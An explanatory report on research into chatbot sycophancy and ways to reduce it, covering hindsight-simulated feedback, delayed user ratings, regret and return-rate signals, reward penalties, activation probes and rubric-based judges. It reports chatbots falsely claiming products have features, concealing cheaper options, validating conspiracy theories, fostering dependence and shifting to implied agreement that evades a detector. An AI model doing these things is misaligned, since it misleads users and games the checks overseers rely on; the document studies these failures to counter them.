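Before training a chatbot on an ensemble, a developer can check whether it is likely to reduce sycophancy by measuring each member's reward tilt on each prompt that contains a false claim. Suppose each of three models favours agreement on 35% of these prompts, about the share that Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models. If the models do so independently, all three will favour agreement on only about 4% of the prompts, and combining them could help with many of the rest. If they all favour agreement on the same 35%, the ensemble will too.

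## Feedback gathered after the consequences are known

A separate judge can catch errors that users miss only if it has evidence they lacked, and one way to get that evidence is to wait. Longer-horizon feedback comes from people who have had time to act on an answer or reconsider it. For example, the user who thought a minimum payment avoids credit-card interest would rate the chatbot's "Exactly" after seeing the next statement. Waiting corrects ratings based on false expectations, but it does much less about flattery that people still enjoy a month later. It also makes the data slower to collect and harder to interpret.

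### How an answer can raise its own rating

The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict this, partly from the advice itself. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the term "foresight value" for the benefit a user expects at this point. A chatbot can increase foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but optimism alone doesn't increase hindsight value, which depends on how things turn out.

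In one example, a customer must have a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets has it. None does, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did.

Suppose buying the right set is worth 1 to the customer, buying a wrong one −1 and leaving the shop 0. If the customer believes with probability q that a set has 8K, the expected value of buying it is

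q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

A confident false "yes" might raise q to 0.95, so the customer expects 0.9 and gets −1. The ratings in the table are invented.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Expected value | Actual value | Rating at once | Rating once the facts are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets have 8K (false) | Buys one | +0.9 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| None has 8K (true) | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

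Immediate ratings train the reward model to prefer the false answer to the true one. Later ratings reverse this preference, but only because the false answer's rating falls sharply, not because the customer likes the disappointing truth any better.

### Training on simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate the user's decision and its outcome, then show that outcome to the evaluator before asking for feedback. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Collecting such feedback from real customers would be slow, and unfair to those who were sold the wrong television.

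They tested it on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants, and each conversation offered three options with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see a table of these features, but the user had to ask. The table left some features unspecified, so the honest answer was sometimes that the chatbot didn't know. The researchers scored each decision with this utility formula:

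- 0 if the user chose nothing
- −1 if the chosen option lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option with the feature, divided by the price paid

Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users, the outcomes and the feedback. For each task, it compared conversations with two chatbots and chose the better service, producing 10,000 training examples. With immediate feedback, the simulated user chose without learning how the purchase had turned out, while with "partial hindsight" the user first learned whether the purchased item met the requirement. The researchers then trained small Llama chatbots on these choices, using either reinforcement learning with a reward model or direct preference optimisation. The table shows the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

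| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, which is worse than buying nothing (a score of 0). With partial hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same contrast.

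The simulated customer's instructions were to rate its satisfaction 1 if the information was misleading and 5 if it was accurate. The customer still gave the deceptive chatbot mostly 5s, because it couldn't see the table of features. Asking raters to reward accuracy evidently doesn't help when they can't check it.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. The researchers used TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, to evaluate a Llama 3 8B model trained only on the shopping task. Its average score on the hallucination tests was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. It also scored higher with hindsight on two other question sets, TruthfulQA and HaluEval. On the sycophancy test, which measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, its score went from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and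 to 0.667 with hindsight. These changes are small, and the researchers report no margins of error for them. Their results are much better evidence that hindsight reduces false claims about products than that it reduces flattery.

### What people thought once they knew the outcome

Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

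| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would conclude that the chatbots were equally good, since a gap of 0.05 is well within chance for groups of this size. An A/B test that counts thumbs-ups could also miss the difference. The first ratings correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. How well a quick rating reflects quality therefore depends partly on how honest the chatbot is.

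The participants were real people, but they did not spend their own money or have to live with a bad television, and a typical session lasted about five minutes. The researchers had also written the requirements and generated the chatbots' replies in advance. The study shows how people respond when they learn that a chatbot misled them, but in ordinary life they may never find out.

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74%.

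### Where simulated hindsight falls short

The simulator can predict what a television will do without using the chatbot's claims about it. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to inflate the customer's expectations, even if some of the simulator's predictions are wrong. In one test they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot's own model. Reinforcement learning still produced a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator.

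A consistent error could do more damage. If a simulator wrongly predicted that every expensive laptop would meet its buyer's needs, a chatbot could earn reward by steering people towards expensive laptops without saying anything false about them.

The researchers also report a failure with a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, got the right racks and had no reason to complain, having no way of learning about the other model. The customer had paid $180 too much, which gave a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. Partial hindsight gives no information about options the customer didn't choose, so it may still reward a chatbot for concealing them.

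More time doesn't solve this problem. Liang and colleagues prove a result about delay in which each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. Feedback gathered after N steps can then misstate the difference in value between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, waiting ten steps leaves an error of up to 31% of the largest possible difference, and waiting 30 steps leaves up to 4%. The guarantee covers consequences that haven't happened yet and assumes the evaluator correctly judges those that have. But the dishwasher's buyer could wait years without noticing the overpayment.

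Products are also unusually easy to simulate, because a list of features is enough to tell whether the customer got what they needed. No such list exists for someone who asks whether to leave a partner or a job. A simulator would have to predict how leaving and staying would each turn out, and developers would have little evidence to check those predictions against. The researchers accept that decisions with several stages will need more adaptive simulations.

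### Asking users again

A developer can collect feedback that reflects real consequences by asking the same user again once those consequences are known. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that does this for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation concerns one of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks for a rating. It later looks for a related email, such as a booking confirmation, shows the user the original conversation and asks for a second rating.

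Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how many ratings changed.

| Quality rated | Raised later | Lowered later |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the revised ratings were lower. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. But another rated an answer more relevant and accurate after reading several papers on the subject.

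With only eight people, these figures are suggestive at best. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and testing five qualities gives up to a 23% chance of at least one such result by luck. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the result wasn't significant, presumably because the changes came from only a few people. About 69% of the captured conversations were about homework, which often has a quick and checkable result.

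Surveying users repeatedly may also change their answers. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more critical of its praise. That effect is promising for research on sycophancy, but it means that users who receive such surveys may judge a chatbot differently from those who don't. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no comparison group that could separate the effect of the questions from that of the consequences.

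A faster alternative uses the next message in the conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the model the user's follow-up and measures how it changes the probability of each token in the earlier answer:

signal = log P(token, given the prompt and the follow-up) − log P(token, given the prompt alone)

Both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. If a user asks for a yes or no and then complains about getting a paragraph, the paragraph's tokens become less likely, so training discourages them. This method needs no survey and catches faults that users notice straight away. But the credit-card user would probably reply to "Exactly" with thanks, because the interest hasn't appeared yet.

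### What regret can and can't detect

Regret seems a natural target for training because people who regret taking advice have usually seen where it led, but they must first recognise the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot had distorted users' beliefs, values or actions. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated.

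The researchers found signs of distorted actions, such as expressions of regret, in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They regard both figures as lower bounds, since many people never come back to report what happened. A reward based on regret would be more likely to catch distorted actions than distorted beliefs, because someone who still believes a conspiracy theory may be grateful for the chatbot's support.

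Short-term ratings also missed the problem. In a separate set of feedback, users gave thumbs-ups at an above-average rate to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. The study didn't collect later ratings from those users, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds.

Low regret is also hard to interpret. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed users over several sessions, found no significant difference in regret between users of personalised and ordinary chatbots. Personalisation may have done no harm, or the question may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. Participants in every group also rated the chatbot more competent in later sessions. A developer who tracked long-term ratings without a control group could mistake the effect of growing familiarity for an improvement in the model.

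### Return rates and what people say they want

It is much easier to record whether people come back than whether they regret anything. Social-media companies have studied return rates for years because they face a similar choice between clicks and longer-term value in their recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects public evidence and the experience of 18 experts, most of them from large platforms.

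Two of their examples support measuring effects over a longer period. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, including one against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active. YouTube showed fewer videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and was rising after three months. Experiments used to decide whether to launch a change typically run one or two weeks, so they would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

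However, the same experts report strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted clicks, likes and viewing time also keeps people coming back. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed ordered mostly by date, and over three months the time these users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A high return rate therefore doesn't show that people approve of what they get.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users liked the engagement-based selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than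 those in the other selection. Those political tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

With chatbots, too, how often people return could differ from how much they approve. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they would be more likely to return to the sycophantic model, and OpenAI employees recalled that users of the flattering HH version came back more often. A developer that trained on return rates might therefore reinforce the flattery it hoped to remove.

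Considered preferences have their own bias. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed made of the tweets that each user said they wanted most. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's selection, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. People who think carefully about what they want from a chatbot may likewise ask for one that shares their opinions. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a larger pool with more civil disagreement might have given a different result.

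### A longer horizon gives more reason to influence users

Extending the reward over future conversations creates another problem, because a chatbot can then increase its reward by changing the user. Suppose an honest answer receives a rating of 0.70 and leaves later ratings at 0.70. Another answer receives only 0.60 but makes the user more dependent on the chatbot, which raises every later rating to 0.75. The honest answer yields more reward over one conversation. Over three, both total 2.10, and from the fourth conversation onwards the other answer is ahead.

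The same numbers could result from an unwelcome correction that proves right and earns the user's trust. Counting ratings over a longer period favours anything that raises future ratings, whether by building justified trust or by encouraging dependence, and the total score doesn't distinguish the two.

In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to hide the drawbacks of risky actions because users who took them gave higher ratings later.

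Hindsight simulation avoided this difficulty because each shopper's requirement was fixed in advance. A chatbot could lie about 8K resolution but could not make the customer stop wanting it. Over months of personal conversations, however, a chatbot can influence what someone believes, whom they trust and what they consider a good outcome. They later know more about the consequences, but they judge them by a standard the chatbot helped to form.

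A developer could limit the problem by asking users at the start what they hope to achieve, then judging the outcome against that answer. But people also change their goals for good reasons, so this would sometimes penalise a chatbot for helping someone reconsider.

### What waiting costs

Delayed feedback may arrive too late to use. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality so often that a satisfaction survey after six months would mostly have covered versions that users no longer had. The results could still inform the next model, but less directly than ratings of that model's own answers.

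Data would also be scarce. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for programmers, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A survey that arrives days later takes more effort to answer. BITE obtained second ratings for 39% of its conversations, but each participant received $40 to $100. That is roughly $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings, though the money also covered interviews and a daily diary.

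Social-media platforms deal with scarce feedback by surveying a small random sample of users about particular posts, then training a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop already used such surveys, which avoid the bias of voluntary clicks by sampling users at random. But one platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. A chatbot trained hard against such a weak predictor could exploit its many errors.

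Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Asking whether a post makes you angry can give quite different results from asking whether it would make people angry. Broad questions about satisfaction with a platform rarely detect the effect of a single change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

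Data on return rates is plentiful, but it raises the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions caused a result. If someone has 30 conversations in a month and then leaves, the developer has only one outcome by which to judge hundreds of answers. A single bad answer may have driven the user away, or they may have finished the project they needed help with. Even in a clean experiment, detecting a rise in retention from 50% to 50.1% would take about four million users in each group. Platforms can analyse past behaviour instead, but then differences between users distort the estimates. The workshop's experts found no agreed method for choosing the weights that keep the most people.

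Connecting an answer to its consequences also requires information about what the user did next. BITE read emails that participants opened in Gmail and kept a local record of the websites they visited. For each case, it asked permission to share only the browsing records from between the conversation and the related email. Most participants had few concerns, although one called the research "a bit personal". People discussing an illness or a divorce may refuse more often, which would leave out some of the conversations where bad advice matters most.

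Developers could avoid much of this tracking by selecting conversations at random and using the chatbot to ask users a week later what happened. They would still depend on users' memory and willingness to answer, and would need a way to remind users of the original conversation without revealing it to others who share the account.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's main follow-up to its April 2025 promise about long-term satisfaction was *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August. The company said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better ways to measure how useful ChatGPT is over time, not just whether people like an answer when they first read it.

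OpenAI says in the post that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. These aims can conflict when someone solves their problem and so has no reason to return.

The company announced other changes at the same time, such as reminders to take a break and more careful answers to personal dilemmas. It had worked with over 90 physicians on scoring guides for complex conversations. Those guides could catch harmful advice that users like, but they reflect experts' judgement rather than users' long-term satisfaction.

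Neither this post nor OpenAI's April one explains how long the company waits before measuring satisfaction, what it asks, how many people answer or how much the result counts. They also don't make clear whether OpenAI uses the measure as part of the training reward or only to evaluate finished models. The chatbot would have much less opportunity to exploit the measure's flaws if OpenAI used it only for evaluation. Neither post gives figures comparing a model trained with the new feedback to one trained without it.

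Meta has disclosed more about one small step in this direction. When Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs as their training signal, they used Meta's data on whether new users stayed, although the link was weak. The reward they trained still predicted hearts rather than retention. In the study of Claude conversations, Anthropic's researchers examined regret and other later signs of harm but did not train a model on them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected delayed ratings from users of commercial chatbots but did not train on them either. Liang and colleagues did train chatbots with hindsight, but used simulated customers.

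## Measuring and penalising unwarranted agreement

Delayed feedback takes days or weeks to arrive and still depends on what users notice. A developer can act sooner by checking the chatbot's answers for unwarranted agreement. The developer can then change the training data that encourages it, subtract a penalty from the reward, score answers against written principles instead of users' preferences, or hold back a model that fails a test. Each method requires distinguishing unwarranted agreement from warranted agreement, and mistakes in either direction cause problems.

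### Rebalancing the preference data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims, for different topics, and for users who seem open or closed to disagreement. Developers can then adjust how much each group of comparisons counts in training.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. In 800 of them the user is right, and raters choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time. In the other 200 the user is wrong, and raters choose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. A reward model that can't tell who is right learns that raters prefer agreement 73% of the time. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers this only to 62.5%. To reach 50%, the smaller group would need six times the total weight of the larger one, and the reward model would then no longer favour agreement, even though the user is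 right in most of the comparisons. Rebalancing should work better with a reward model that can recognise false claims, because the extra weight then teaches it when to prefer a correction.

Reweighting the training comparisons can also backfire. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, so giving those comparisons more weight would reinforce the unwarranted agreement the developer wants to remove. The developer would have to give them less weight or collect new judgements from other people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using more representative groups of annotators, but they didn't train a model on rebalanced data.

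An older experiment gives reason for caution about data fixes in general. According to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four models on questions about language research whose correct answers didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on such questions, but the improvement didn't carry over to politics or philosophy.

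### Screening data for the traits they teach

Reading millions of training examples is impractical, but a developer can measure what they do inside a model. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. As Lambert explains, the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and automatically produces answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The vector is the difference between their average activations:

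v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The developer scores a training example by measuring how far the model's activations on it lie in the direction of v (the projection). Adding a multiple of v to the activations as the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. This steering isn't always reliable. In an earlier experiment that Papadatos and Freedman describe, subtracting a sycophancy vector made two Llama 2 models less sycophantic, but so did adding it.

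A high projection may only mean that the model already talks that way. The developer can therefore compare the projection of each training answer with that of the model's own answer to the same prompt. The gap between them is called the projection difference. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested this measure on small Qwen and Llama models, using fine-tuning data known to cause broad misbehaviour. The study scored the examples, filtered out the worst and measured how sycophantic the resulting model was. It reports that for Qwen, projection difference beat influence functions, an established way of estimating how each example changes a model, on every dataset and was the best method tested on two of them. The Llama results also favoured the vector-based methods.

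Yang and colleagues used a closely related technique to look for the origins of sycophancy in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They took 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user describes their background and gives an opinion. Each question had two versions that differed only in the last token, which was the letter of either the option that agreed with the user or the other option. After checking that the resulting vector could make each model more or less sycophantic, they projected the data from every training stage onto it.

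The four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from supervised fine-tuning. Preference datasets scored about as high on average in two of the three families, but there was much less preference data. A developer that screened only its preference data would therefore miss much of the material that could teach sycophancy. The researchers caution that a high projection doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour. A vector derived from single-letter answers to opinion questions may also be poor at detecting extravagant praise for a poem.

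Another limit of screening is that it can detect only traits somebody chose beforehand, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) warns. Screening for sycophancy, for example, would not have found Meta's premature goodbyes. The paper compared two kinds of training text that taught a model the same seven false facts, and one kind caused more misbehaviour. It checked the texts against eight persona vectors, and only sycophancy separated the two kinds for every fact. According to the paper, this result may not hold for texts written another way.

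### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

If the data remain biased, the developer can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out how large the correction has to be. As before, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers to a false claim, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

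new odds = old odds × m₁/m₀

Now subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), so

new odds = old odds × exp(−βλ) × m₁/m₀

The odds stay the same if exp(−βλ) × m₁/m₀ = 1, which gives λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer and needs no penalty. The full rule is

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀))

If all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another, log(m₁/m₀) is β times the reward tilt, the average advantage of agreement. The β cancels, so a penalty of exactly 0.5 offsets a tilt of 0.5. The table shows the effect on a model that initially agrees with the false claim 30% of the time and trains at β = 5.

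| Penalty λ | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.77 | 10% |

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty prevents a rise in agreement while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so training still favours a clear, kind correction over a muddled one as strongly as before.

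But the smallest penalty only returns agreement with the user's opinion to its rate before preference training. For the fine-tuned models that Yang and colleagues tested, that rate was between about 80% and 92%. A developer that wants less agreement has to choose a larger penalty, as in the last row of the table.

The right penalty also depends on β when rewards vary within each group. In the earlier example, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.41 above a correction and the tenth, a fawning one, scores 4.6 below it. At β = 0.05 no penalty is necessary, but at β = 5 the formula gives a penalty of 0.39. A developer that raises β to train harder without recalculating the penalty could see agreement rise again.

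Calculating m₁ and m₀ for every prompt would take a lot of sampling, and the results might not apply to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false claim, set so that average agreement doesn't rise. Agreement can still rise on some of those prompts if it falls on others.

### Finding sycophancy inside the reward model

The formula assumes that something can tell the training program which answers agree. Papadatos and Freedman built such a detector from the reward model's own activations. Their probe is a single layer of weights that converts those activations into a sycophancy score S, which is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. They trained it on four labelled datasets, two of multiple-choice questions and two of open-ended ones, and then changed the reward to

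new reward = old reward − λ × S

They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward between answers to the same prompt. This kept the original reward more influential than the penalty.

In the test, a chatbot commented on each of 300 poems when the user gave no opinion, when the user said "I really like the poem", and when the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments on a liked or disliked poem were more positive than those made when the user gave no opinion. The positivity gap is the rate of more positive comments for liked poems minus the rate for disliked poems. It is zero for a chatbot that ignores the user's taste and 100 percentage points for one that follows it completely.

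Papadatos and Freedman used the reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments. As the number of comments grew, the gap widened with the original reward from UltraRM, a public reward model with 13 billion parameters, but narrowed with the adjusted reward. The reward model therefore contained enough information to identify sycophancy even though its score encouraged it. Similarly, Claude 2's reward model could choose more truthful answers when the conversation included a request for them.

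Papadatos and Freedman only selected among finished answers. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test of the probe, because the chatbot could learn new ways of phrasing agreement that the probe scores as harmless. The formula also gives a bonus to answers with a negative S, so a chatbot might earn reward by being conspicuously independent. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they left measuring how much the penalty reduces performance for later work.

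### Agreement that is hard to detect

A chatbot could tell the user with the credit card, "Paying on time every month is a great habit, and it keeps your account in good standing." Both statements are true, but the reply leaves the user believing that no interest is building up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader has separate categories for omission and implicit validation because agreement often takes these forms. A chatbot can also match a user's unjustified certainty, or describe a quarrel without acknowledging the absent person's side.

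Shapira and colleagues regard this as the main practical difficulty, since neutrality and soft endorsement can look alike and training may exploit any consistent error in the detector. Such errors can do a lot of damage. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a false claim agree openly, 10% agree by implication and 70% correct the user. Both kinds of agreement have a tilt of 0.5, and the developer trains at β = 5 with a penalty of 0.5 that applies only to open agreement.

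| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | 20% | 9% |
| Implied agreement | 10% | 58% |
| Correction | 70% | 33% |

Sycophancy as measured by the detector would have halved, while the total would have risen from 30% to 67%. A developer can guard against this by having people, or a grader not used in training, check a sample of the new model's answers. Meta's grader was about 92% accurate on answers from models that hadn't been trained against it, but it might be less accurate on answers from one that had.

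### Judges that follow written principles

A developer can replace the judgments of thousands of raters with an AI judge, a language model that scores each answer against a written description of what a good answer does. The scores then serve as the reward. Anyone can read this rubric, and it can include rules that raters don't have to follow when they give a thumbs-up, such as never confirming a false claim out of kindness.

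AI judges also make mistakes. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the filters let subtle deception through. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a different weakness, the wording of the rubric. They started with 3,602 values drawn from real chatbot conversations and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, a Claude model wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that favoured its opposite.

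The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but some of the resulting rubrics clearly encouraged it. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the supportiveness rubric rewarded validating the user's views and penalised challenging them.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, against each of the 40 rubrics and against a neutral judge. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt and converts each score r into

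(r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Because of the division, a judge that consistently scores agreement slightly higher can push the chatbot toward agreement as strongly as one that scores it much higher. The table compares the two sets of rubrics on messages written to provoke sycophancy.

| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement, emphasised minus suppressed |
|---|---|
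| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

At the end of training, models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the suppressed values and 37.89% for the neutral judge. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It was still growing when training stopped.

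This is good evidence that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not that most do. The researchers had selected the values for this purpose, and with 20 values chosen at random the gaps went in both directions. They also used only one small model and one training method. The change is small compared with the neutral model's rate of almost 38%, most of which must have a cause other than the emphasised values. A rubric is still easier to correct than ratings, because a developer can find and delete a sentence that discourages corrections but can't do the same with the preferences behind a million clicks.

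### Training GPT-5 on sycophancy scores

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored each of the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used the scores directly as a reward in training. OpenAI had used a new system prompt as a stopgap in April 2025, but the card notes that such prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

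The offline test uses a fixed set of messages that could provoke a sycophantic answer. The live comparison uses a random sample of answers from an early A/B test.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | – |

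The offline score fell by 64% for the fast model and 72% for the reasoning model. The live results matter more because the messages came from ordinary users rather than a set OpenAI chose in advance. They also fit complaints from users who found GPT-5 less validating than its predecessor.

The figures are hard to interpret. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. GPT-4o was also an easy model to beat, since its sycophancy had prompted the work. OpenAI calls the live results preliminary and doesn't explain what a score of 0.052 means in terms of actual answers. It also doesn't say whether the same grader supplied the reward and scored the test. If so, some of the gain could come from agreement that the grader overlooks.

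OpenAI also continued to use user preferences in GPT-5, which included a router that chose which model should answer. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included measured correctness and how often users preferred a response.

### Results from 2026

In a comparison by Meta's researchers in October 2026, 14 models given no profile or history agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the test messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the rates of some Claude models as near the floor. The percentages are weak evidence about everyday use, but all the models received the same messages, and the spread shows that a very low rate is achievable on this kind of test. Meta's researchers were comparing their own company's models with competitors' models.

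OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for problems that develop over a long conversation. Simulated users try to draw the model into unhealthy emotional reliance and react to what it writes. A grader checks every message from the model against OpenAI's policies, not just the last one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still confirm a user's false belief about interest rates.

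The card also describes a safer use for user feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then checked whether Astra repeated it. The company used complaints to find possible failures and checked the facts separately to judge the new answers, so the model was not rewarded for pleasing the person who complained.

Testing by journalists is much less systematic. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a writer tried five ways of drawing flattery from ChatGPT with a new account. ChatGPT rejected the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, even after she claimed to have researched it, and advised her not to leave a secure job for an app she had no skills to build. When she asked it to guess her intelligence from a short conversation, it called her "clearly above average" and argued for this in detail before listing reasons for doubt.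 Five tests by one person can't establish how often ChatGPT flatters users, but they suggest that a benchmark limited to factual claims could miss personal flattery.

### Has a sycophancy test stopped a launch?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. The GPT-5 card shows that the company now measures sycophancy, but it gives no score above which OpenAI would have held the model back. The Astra card describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it widely. OpenAI introduced these along with other controls on models with dangerous hacking abilities, so they don't show that a flattering model would face the same barrier.

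There doesn't seem to be a public case of a sycophancy score stopping a launch, but the tests may still have influence, because a company can quietly discard a candidate or retrain it before setting a launch date. Outsiders could better judge a promise to block sycophantic models if developers published a limit before testing and then reported how many candidates exceeded it. The limit would also need to hold when an A/B test favours the flattering version, as one did at OpenAI in April 2025.

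### When a chatbot disagrees too much

Penalising agreement with claims wrongly flagged as false can make a chatbot contradict people who are right. Suppose a user correctly says that paying the full credit card balance on time normally avoids interest on purchases. A model agrees 90% of the time, and the reward is otherwise the same for agreeing and disagreeing. If the detector flags the claim as false and applies a penalty of 0.5, training at β = 5 cuts agreement to 42%.

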